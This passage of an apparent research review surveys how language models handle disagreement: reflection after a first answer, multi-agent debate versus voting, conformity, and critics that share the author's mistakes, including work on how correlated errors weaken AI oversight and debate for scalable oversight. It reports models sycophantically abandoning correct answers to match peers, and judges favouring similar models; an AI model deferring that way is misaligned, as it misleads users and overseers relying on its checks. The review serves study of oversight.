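| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to self-disagreement. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought contained more conflicts on average than DeepSeek-V3's (3.2 against 1.5), but they were also longer, and the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for length.

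A comparison of this kind can't show that the behaviours help, so the researchers also changed one directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of a small Llama model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. The researchers amplified this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

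Amplifying the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Amplification also increased all four conversational behaviours, as well as checking and backtracking. Random conversational features helped much less, though accuracy was still about 4 points higher with them than with random non-conversational features.

This is the paper's best evidence that something about the conversational style matters, but it isn't clear that disagreement is what matters. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the unsteered model writes one short paragraph and gives an equation that breaks the rules, while the steered model tries one combination after another at great length. The researchers adjusted for length when they counted behaviours, but not when they reported the headline accuracies. Part of the gain may come from the feature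 making the model keep trying.

In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%, with no reward for conversational behavior. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout training. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to find answers with fewer changes of approach.

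Conflict may have become more common because it helped, or because a model that has learned to search writes "no luck" more often. To test which, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 500 dialogues between invented characters and another on 500 monologues that solved the same problems, then trained both with reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue-trained copy reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue-trained copy 28%, though the gap later closed. With a small Llama model, accuracy at step 150 was 40% after training on dialogues and 18% after training on monologues.

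However, the dialogues differed from the monologues in more than the number of voices. In one printed example, a character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers and another character objects, while the monologue for the same problem goes straight to the solution. The dialogues may have helped because they showed mistakes and corrections, which a monologue could also include.

### What the labels measure

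The judge model's labels seem to capture how the text reads. Its counts of conflict agreed well with a human rater's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge also estimated the number of "perspectives" in each chain of thought and described the personality and expertise of each. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical verifier. To validate this method, the researchers tested it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and the judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number.

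A human debate has a true number of speakers, but one model writes every word of a chain of thought, so there is no true number for the judge to find. The judge's instructions also list "wait", "but", "let me check" and a switch to verification as possible signs of a new perspective. A model that often writes "Wait, let me check" will tend to get a higher count, even if the check could never have changed its answer. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

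The transitions in *First Try Matters* come closer to measuring sincere disagreement than the conversational labels do, because they record whether the model's answer changed rather than whether the text sounds like disagreement. When a model writes "Wait, let me check" and then finds that its answer was right, the judge may count a new perspective while Kang's method counts a confirmation, and both descriptions would be accurate.

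### Before and after commitment

The two sets of findings would fit together if conflict helps a model before it commits to an answer, and the model then confirms that answer instead of challenging it. Neither group tested this inference, but several details support it.

*First Try Matters*, by Kang's group, measured only what follows the first candidate answer, while Kim's group counted behaviours in the whole chain of thought. By Kang's figures, more than half of the average chain comes before the first candidate, so *First Try Matters* could have missed a lot of useful conflict.

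Countdown makes this especially likely. The model can check each attempt with simple arithmetic, so it can reliably reject failed attempts, and once it finds a valid solution it has nothing left to correct. In the steered model's printed solution, "Wait" repeatedly introduces a new attempt until the model finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) is 75. After that, "Wait" introduces two checks, and both confirm the answer.

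The effect of difficulty also suggests that most of the conflict comes before the first answer. On harder problems, DeepSeek-R1 showed more conflict, while Kang's models took longer to reach a first answer and reflected less afterwards. If most of the conflict came after the first answer, we would expect harder problems to increase both conflict and later reflection. This evidence is tentative because the studies used different problems.

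Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the conflicting findings, since both studies include DeepSeek-R1-0528. But the length-adjusted difference in conflict was close to zero for that large model, so the evidence for useful conflict is weakest there.

A model might also confirm its answer for reasons unrelated to commitment. It may offer an answer only once it has run out of objections, so it has none left to raise when it reflects. Or the wrong answers that survive reflection may come from problems that are too hard for the model. Chen's intervention is some evidence against this last explanation, since the models fixed 43 of 62 such errors when the researchers pushed them to reflect differently.

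A first test could use DeepSeek-R1-0528's chains of thought from a single set of problems. Researchers would locate the first candidate answer in each chain with Kang's method and have a judge label conflicts without knowing where that answer falls. They could then compare the number of conflicts per thousand words before and after the answer, and how often those conflicts lead to a different approach or answer.

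To test whether timing causes the difference, the researchers could amplify the surprise feature only before the first answer in some attempts and only after it in others, for the same number of tokens. The small Llama model from the steering experiment would suit this test, since Kang's group studied a Llama model of the same size and origin. If the inference is right, amplifying the feature early should raise accuracy more than amplifying it late. They would need to count the right answers the model abandons as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

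It would take another experiment to tell whether the model sticks with a wrong first answer because it has committed to it or because the problem is hard. The experiment would use problems that the model solves in only some attempts. Researchers would take chains of thought with a wrong first answer and have the model continue from two versions, one intact and one without the line that states the answer. If stating an answer keeps the model from correcting it, the model should recover more often when that line is removed. If it does equally badly with both versions, the problem is probably in the reasoning that led to the answer. The model would also start over from the problem alone, to show how often it succeeds just by getting another try.

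## What happens to disagreement when several language models discuss an answer?

A model that reflects alone mostly confirms its first answer. Multi-agent discussion adds other models, some of which may have started with a different answer.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each model first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In the next round, it receives the question again with its own previous response and the other models' responses, and writes an updated answer. After a set number of rounds, often two or three, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The prompt calls the other responses "additional advice", which somewhat encourages the models to defer.

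The procedure comes from Du and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. Liang and colleagues argued the same year that once a single model is confident in an answer, further reflection doesn't give it new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. A second model with a different answer might provide them, which is a reason to expect discussion to help. Kang's later findings about reflection are consistent with this account of single models, but they don't show that discussion solves the problem. If a group beats a single model, the cause could be the discussion or just the vote at the end.

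### What the vote contributes

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats discussion as a martingale, a process in which a model's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. A model's belief in an answer is roughly the chance that it would give that answer if asked. A particular discussion can raise or lower this belief, but the changes average out to zero.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Three copies of a model each assign a probability of 0.6 to the right answer. Each copy states an answer drawn at random according to its probabilities, then moves its probability for the right answer halfway toward the share of the other two copies that gave that answer.

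| Other copies that gave the right answer | Chance of this | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 0.80 |
| One | 48% | 0.55 |
| Neither | 16% | 0.30 |

The expected new belief is 0.36 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.30, which is 0.60 again. Each copy moves toward the others, but the others are also right only 60% of the time.

Voting, by contrast, helps immediately. A majority of the three copies is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. If the copies vote after one round of discussion instead, the majority is right 63.9% of the time, because the copies have started to adopt one another's errors. If they keep talking until they always agree, the figure falls to 60%, the accuracy of a single copy, because the whole gain came from combining independent answers.

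*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between models that discussed their answers and models that answered independently, when both used the same method of combining answers.

The result depends on three assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If the models can check each other's arguments, right answers should be more persuasive and belief in them should rise, though a common misconception could have the opposite effect. The second is that the copies learn nothing from trying the question again, whereas a real model may do better on a second attempt whatever its peers wrote. The third is that the copies are equally accurate. A strong model that moves halfway toward two weak ones will usually get worse.

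Models may also follow the majority more closely than in the example. If every copy adopted the majority's answer, each would be right 64.8% of the time instead of 60%, but the group's answer would be no more accurate than a vote taken before the discussion.

### Giving up right answers

Wynn and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the vote before and after discussion. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups answered questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic subjects) and GSM8K (school maths).

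Discussion lowered the score in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, since each test used samples of 100 questions, but nearly all the large ones were losses. The worst loss was in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals, whose score fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU.

Discussion did better on school maths, where six of the ten groups improved. For example, a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas went from 88.4% to 92.8%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 93.2% by itself, so anyone who knew it was the best model could have used it alone. The same was true of the largest gain in the study, where a group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on that test.

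When models changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other models shared it. This may be a reasonable policy rather than sycophancy, although it looks like social pressure. A model that disagrees with two equally good models is probably wrong, so it makes sense to defer to them even though that will sometimes mean giving up a right answer. When Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, the harmful changes didn't decrease, and in many cases they increased.

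*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the disagreement collapse rate. Among questions on which the models disagree at first and at least one of them is right, it is the share on which they fail to end up unanimously right. For two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86.36% after five rounds of discussion. The pair scored 83.7% overall, compared with 85.0% for a single model.

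The term "disagreement collapse" is somewhat misleading, because it usually means that models changed their answers to agree, but here it also covers pairs that never settle their disagreement. The 86.36% therefore includes both models that changed their answers and models that kept them.

Adding a judge, Qwen3-32B, to choose between the two Llamas' answers reduced the rate to 41.18% and brought accuracy to 85.3%. Part of the reduction follows from the definition, since a judge that must choose can't leave a disagreement unresolved. Choosing at random between one right and one wrong answer would give a rate of 50%, so the judge was only somewhat better than chance.

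Mixing models didn't help the pairs much either. Qwen and Llama together had a rate of 80.41% on CommonsenseQA and scored 81.0%, lower than either scored alone. Adding a third model made more difference. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one Qwen scored 66.5%, two scored 66.6% and three scored 72.1%. Two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0%. This is what one would expect if the gains came from voting, because a majority can't outvote anyone until there are three voters. But Yao and colleagues compared the groups only with a single model, so we can't tell from their scores how well three answers would have done without discussion.

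They blame sycophancy for much of the collapse. GPT-5-mini rated how far each model echoed the others, and these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often the model abandoned right answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures partly overlap. The rating instructions tell GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match the others.

A more direct test varied the models' instructions on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that agrees even if that reduces accuracy. The worst groups were usually made up of peacemakers. The best often combined troublemakers and peacemakers, presumably because a correction only helps if another model accepts it. But for two Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87% across all combinations. The largest difference, 5.9 points, came from Qwen and Llama on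 MMLU-Pro. The best combination also looks better than it is because it was picked from dozens tested on the same questions.

### Discussion or another try alone

To tell whether a model benefits from its peers or just from another attempt, researchers need to compare it with models that revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using teams of ten copies of a small model. In one condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasons. In another, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether longer prompts alone changed the results. Each team answered once, revised twice and then voted.

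The table shows the percentage of problems each team got right and, for comparison, the percentage one copy got right with a single answer. GSM-Hard contains maths word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions from difficult subjects such as college physics.

| Problems | Model | Single answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
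| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Revising alone beat discussion in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Revising alone also used less than half as many tokens. Someone comparing only the first two columns of scores would conclude that discussion more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in maths.

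Revising alone worked surprisingly well, given that Huang and colleagues had found that models often got worse when they did it. The vote can't fully explain this, because for about 60% of the maths problems, none of the ten Qwens had the right answer in the first round. The revision may have helped by giving the models more room to work, since the first prompt allowed only four lines of reasoning. Consistent with this, a single copy with ten times the output allowance did about as well as the ten-copy discussion, or better.

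Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways discussion can fail. The first is conformity. Models adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure includes cases where the most common answer was right, so it doesn't measure harmful conformity alone. The rate was already 77.2% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard when each copy saw only two peers.

The second is fragility, where reading other responses disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers on GSM-Hard, but the researchers attribute most of its apparent decline there to replies cut off by a 350-token limit. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14.8%.

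The third is that the vote can discard right answers. On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Llamas had the right answer to 69.3% of the questions, but the team got 45.0% right. This difference overstates how much knowledge the vote lost, because a model can be right by chance. Ten random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 94% of the time.

They also report that the Qwens on MMLU-Hard gained individually from discussion, because the copies fixed 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of their right ones. But about 60% of the answers were right to begin with, so these percentages amount to nearly equal numbers of answers gained and lost. Much as in the toy example, the copies often changed their minds, but their average accuracy hardly changed.

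### Facts that drop out

The measures so far cover only the models' answers, but a discussion may also lose the evidence that those answers should rest on. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss in discussions of yes-or-no questions about news stories and moral disputes from Reddit. The researchers used GPT-5 to break the background to each question into short factual statements and mark as critical the ones that could change a reader's judgement. They gave each model some of the facts and an initial position, then counted how many of the critical facts still appeared in any model's response after each round.

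After three rounds, GPT-4.1 had lost up to about 72% of the critical facts in news stories. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%, depending on the questions and on which models could read each other's responses. A fact counts as lost if no model mentions it, so some of the loss could be ordinary summarising. But when GPT-4.1 wrote three rounds of responses to news questions without any interaction, it lost only 19.2%, compared with 67.8% when every model could read all the others, so most of that loss came from the interaction.

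The models' positions grew more alike as the facts disappeared from the discussion. Telling the models to be stubborn preserved much more of the disagreement but hardly any more of the facts, so a group can keep disagreeing even as its members stop mentioning the reasons for the disagreement.

Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing different models slows the loss of critical facts from news stories, since a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of them. The evidence for this is thin, because the mixed group did about as well as the average of groups made up of only one of these models. When every model could read all the others, those single-model groups kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%, which averages 56.2%.

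The lost facts can affect the final judgement. The groups reached the wrong verdict on 19.2% of the moral disputes that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. This isn't a fair estimate of the overall harm, because it leaves out the cases that the single model got wrong, where the groups could have done better. The damage was more obvious when one model in a GPT-4.1 group received false information and an opposing position. The falsehood ended up in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it could read the full article.

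### Corrections

A collapse rate leaves out the wrong answers that discussion fixes. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts both collapses and corrections. Three copies of a model answer a multiple-choice question and discuss it for three rounds. A collapse is a right initial majority that becomes wrong, and a correction is the reverse. With GLM-4.6, discussion of 200 questions produced six collapses and five corrections, so the score changed only from 152 to 151.

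Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses across 6,925 discussions of MMLU-Pro questions. In 6,525 of these discussions, all between open models, keeping the group's initial majority answer would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, reducing accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

This is the best evidence in favour of discussion, and it contradicts the simple constant-belief model, which predicts roughly as many collapses as corrections. However, some of the corrections may not have overturned a real majority. The researchers broke ties alphabetically, so three copies with three different answers could count as a wrong majority, and settling on the right answer would then count as a correction.

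The gain also doesn't have to come from reading other models' answers. In a follow-up with 12 combinations of models and questions, Li and colleagues had each copy revise its answer privately, starting from the same initial answers as in the discussion. Private revision was 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate than discussion if ties counted as wrong. If ties instead received the average credit for a random choice, private revision ranged from 1.62 points worse than discussion to 0.38 points better. So a good part of discussion's advantage came from producing a majority where there would otherwise have been a tie. Ties are presumably rarer with ten copies, which might help explain why Bertalanič and Fortuna found no such advantage.

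How often a model changes its answer is a poor guide to whether discussion helps it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.15%. Reasoning models also lost some correct majorities and fixed some wrong ones. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b lost 43 of 1,384 correct majorities through discussion and fixed 78 of 488 wrong ones. Both numbers were smaller at medium effort.

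It is hard to stop harmful discussions early without also stopping useful ones. Most collapses (149 of the 253) began in the first round, but early disagreement also came before many of the corrections. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions with unusually many collapses, keeping the initial answer whenever the majority changed in the first round prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. That is a small net gain of 18, on the set most favourable to the rule.

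### When the minority is right

He and colleagues studied the disagreements that remain after models discuss an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different assigned personality, discuss 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Choosing the right side every time would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. Always siding with the dissenter would have fixed 175 answers but spoiled 511, by the researchers' count.

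Their program, Minority Sentinel, tries to identify when the majority is wrong. It uses 22 features of the discussion, such as how often models changed position, how much support each side's reasoning received and whether the dissenter introduced new evidence. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. A set of decision trees, trained on discussions with known answers, turns the features into a probability that the dissenter is right. The program overrules the majority only if this probability is high enough.

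Minority Sentinel overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the discussions and decided for itself, it corrected 70 answers but made 94 correct ones wrong. He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor result to blind spots it shares with the three models. But GPT-4o also overruled more than three times as many majorities, and only Minority Sentinel had a threshold tuned to avoid harmful reversals. The researchers chose that threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they used to score Minority Sentinel, so the 1.71-point gain is probably an overestimate. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points.

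The program did best on school maths, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. On CommonsenseQA the dissenter was right in 47% of the splits, so overruling the majority could have helped much more, but the program did so only five times and was wrong twice. In a maths problem, a dissenter can point to the line where the others made an arithmetic mistake, and anyone can check it. Mistakes on commonsense questions are rarely as clear, and several of the answers may sound reasonable.

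## Does a critic have to make different mistakes from the author?

A majority vote among copies of a model can correct mistakes that only a few of them make, but no vote or discussion among them will catch a mistake that they all make. Similarly, a single critic won't catch a mistake it shares with the author. How much this matters depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases.

Suppose two checkers review the same work, each misses a share p of the faults, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0 they miss the same fault only as often as chance would produce, and at r = 1 they always miss the same ones. The share of faults that both miss is

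p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each checker misses 30% of faults, both miss 9% at r = 0, 21.6% at r = 0.6 and 30% at r = 1. The second checker therefore catches 70%, 28% or none of the faults the first missed.

Two checkers that make different mistakes will also reject more sound work between them, because they raise invented objections to different pieces of it. The selective checker from the start of this report missed 30% of faulty answers and rejected 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results when two such checkers must both approve an answer, assuming that 80% of answers are right to begin with and that the correlation between the checkers is the same for both kinds of error.

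| Correlation | Faulty answers approved by both | Sound answers approved by both | Chance that an answer approved by both is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 81% | 97.3% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 86.4% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 92.3% |

Independence can matter more than skill. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are correlated at r = 0.6, together they leave 21.6% of faults undetected. An independent second checker could miss 72% of faults and the pair would still do equally well, since 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216.

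### Asking the same model again

Repeating a check helps with mistakes that a model makes by chance. Suppose that copies of a model never reject sound work, but all miss the same fifth of the faults. Each copy also misses one in eight of the other faults, independently of the other copies. One copy then misses 30% of the faults, two copies both miss 21.3%, three all miss 20.2%, and a hundred would still all miss 20%.

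Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint without peer review, gives a general version of this ceiling:

I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

Here G is the answer, T is whether it is correct, A₁ to Aₖ are the verdicts of k critiques, and Z is a hidden variable that describes the shared blind spots. I is mutual information, or how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case for someone who has already seen the answer. The proof assumes that someone who knew Z would learn nothing more about correctness from the verdicts, so no number of verdicts can reveal more about it than Z does. In the example, Z could be whether the work has a fault outside the blind spot. A hundred critiques come very close to revealing that, but they can't reveal anything else about whether the work is correct.

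The bound could be high, so it doesn't show that self-critique is weak. Researchers can also always invent a Z after the fact that satisfies the assumption. Brilliant states both points and says the bound is useful in practice only if researchers define the blind spots in advance, for example with an existing list of 17 kinds of error. Nobody has yet used the bound to predict how a particular model's self-critique will fail.

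Still, the bound explains why repeated approvals can produce false confidence. One approval from the selective checker triples the odds that an answer is right. Three approvals from independent checkers of the same quality would multiply the odds by 27, but three from copies that always agree would only triple them.

### How often models fail together

A critic may have learned the same mistakes as the author even if it is a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice among the wrong options would produce 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, they did so 42.3%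 of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Choosing a critic from another company helps somewhat. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes. In the HELM regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer adds only about 2. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

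These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not the r in the formula. They matter most for a critic that approves whatever matches its own answer. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and the critic is wrong on half of the questions that the author gets wrong. If the critic picked among the wrong options at random, it would approve 17% of the author's wrong answers. If the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, it approves 30%.

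Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used a strong model's own answers as the answer key. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

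similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

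Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Adjusting for the answering models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. The adjustment is imperfect because it used those multiple-choice scores, which may not fully reflect the quality of the free-text answers.

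Similarity also matters when one model labels another's training data. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had been less alike.

Their finding that more capable models make more similar errors comes from comparing 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models that give the same correct answer would then both be marked wrong. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how similar the errors of today's strongest models are when they review code or essays.

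*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of them every model chose the same wrong option, while on others the models were split. In the second case, a critic could have helped even if its own answer was wrong, as long as it differed from the author's, because two different answers can't both be right.

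Shared mistakes also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the models had each been right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses.

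### Mistakes about what needs judgment

Models can also share mistakes about what kind of check a rule needs. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models from three companies sort the conditions that rules impose into those a fixed procedure can settle, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. If a model classes a condition that needs judgment as one a procedure can settle, a program will approve actions that nobody has really assessed.

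On 231 conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o classified 41 of them as ones a fixed procedure could settle, and Llama classified 145 that way. When all four models chose a fixed procedure, they were right 97% of the time, against a base rate of 66%. On 73 rules for a working credit agent, all four tended to choose fixed procedures, and their unanimous choices were right only 83% of the time, against a base rate of 67%. Rules with field names like "customer_consent_logged" look as if a program could check them, even when someone has to judge whether the customer really consented.

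The contrast illustrates well why agreement among models can't by itself show that they are right, but the 83% is based on only seven mistakes among 41 unanimous choices. It also depends on how Rhodes classified 20 rules that need both a fixed check and judgment. Counting them as checkable would leave only four rules in the whole set that need judgment, so at least 90% of the unanimous choices would be right.

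Rhodes also tried testing the choices with another model. For each of 173 conditions from the AI Act, the test compared an automatic check's results with a reference judge's verdicts. Checks that matched the judge on the first cases usually matched it on new ones too, and agreement on new cases rose from 30% to 77% across the groups. But this mostly showed that the checks could reproduce the judge's verdicts. The share of conditions that a fixed procedure could actually settle varied between 56% and 79% without rising steadily. The 79% figure was due in large part to 16 conditions on which the judge always gave the same verdict.

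### The value of knowledge the other model lacks

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for how much two models gain from debate when they know different things. The paper represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a many-dimensional space. One preferred direction represents a good answer, and the more of it a model's knowledge covers, the higher the model scores, up to a maximum of 1.

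Let K be the better model's score alone, and η the useful knowledge that only the other model has. This extra knowledge lies at right angles to the first model's, so by Pythagoras' theorem the combined score is √(K² + η²), and

advantage of debate = √(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006 to the score, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2, so six times as much private knowledge gives about 32 times the benefit. When η is small, the benefit is roughly η²/(2K), so a critic that knows almost the same things as the author is hardly worth running. If both models have the same knowledge, η is 0 and debate adds nothing.

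No score can exceed 1, so K² + η² can't either, and the advantage can never be more than 1 − K. With K at 0.8, for example, η can be at most 0.6. Young's remark that the advantage "grows without bound" as the models become more different therefore doesn't follow from the formula.

The theorem also assumes an ideal debate, which reaches the best answer that the two models' pooled knowledge allows and has a judge who scores answers perfectly. It therefore measures the value of pooling knowledge, which a real debate might not achieve. The linear scoring is also a simplification, as Young acknowledges. It sums separate contributions, so it doesn't capture how a single serious fault can ruin an otherwise good answer. Finally, the theorem accounts for differences in knowledge but not for chance. Two copies of a model have an η of 0, but one can still catch a slip that the other happened to make.

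Young also shows that rewarding opposition too strongly can prevent models from combining their knowledge. In a simple game, each model either contributes its knowledge or argues strategically for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1.0 if both contribute, 0.8 if both argue strategically and 0.5 if they do different things. Each model also receives a bonus for arguing strategically. The first model chooses, taking into account that the second will see its choice. If the bonus is above 0.2, the difference between 1.0 and 0.8, the first model does better by arguing strategically. The second then does the same, and the answer scores 0.8.

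In Young's game, the models receive the bonus for arguing strategically whether or not they win, so the result doesn't show that every reward for winning has this effect. The result matters most when a good answer needs something from both models, and much less when the critic only has to point out an error.

### Can one model serve as two?

Using a second model costs money and adds complexity, so developers often try to get a different perspective from the model they already have. They can give it a fresh conversation, a different role or different information.

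In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) tested different roles with VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. One model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, plays an Advocate who looks for support for a hypothesis, a Skeptic who challenges it and an Arbitrator who decides. If the Advocate's and Skeptic's claims are too similar, the system runs both roles again and forbids each from repeating the other's points.

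On 40 hypotheses, the opposing roles produced claims with an average similarity of 0.852, compared with 0.918 when both roles had the same kind of prompt. The system marked 22.0% of claims as contested with opposing roles, compared with 15.4% with similar prompts. This shows that instructions can make one model say different things, but a Skeptic told to object will make different claims from an Advocate whether or not its objections are valid. The 0.852 average is also still slightly above 0.85, the level that VerifyAgent treats as a collapse of the roles.

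A single critic with no opponent marked 20.1% of claims as contested, so most of the increase didn't require opposing roles. The rate of poorly supported claims was 21.7% with VerifyAgent and 25.9% with the single critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Eze had no verified answers for the hypotheses and didn't test a mixture of models, so the experiment can't show whether the roles made different mistakes.

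A fresh conversation removes the leniency that comes from seeing work as one's own, but Brilliant considers it only an "engineering heuristic" because the model keeps any blind spots from its training. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews from a fresh conversation with reviews from the original conversation and from other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. A program compared the reviews' findings with the 150 planted errors. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reported errors that were planted.

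Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, which is not a reliable difference. It also found largely the same errors in both. When we pair one review from each setting, both reviews found an average of 59.9% of the errors that either found, about the same overlap as between two reviews from the same setting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request.

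Giving the critic different information is more promising in principle. A copy that has read a document the author never saw has private knowledge in Young's sense, at least on questions the document helps answer. Song's experiment didn't test this, because it only withheld information from reviewers. Hiding the original request changed the other models' scores by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test whether the changes were statistically reliable.

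### Same model or another

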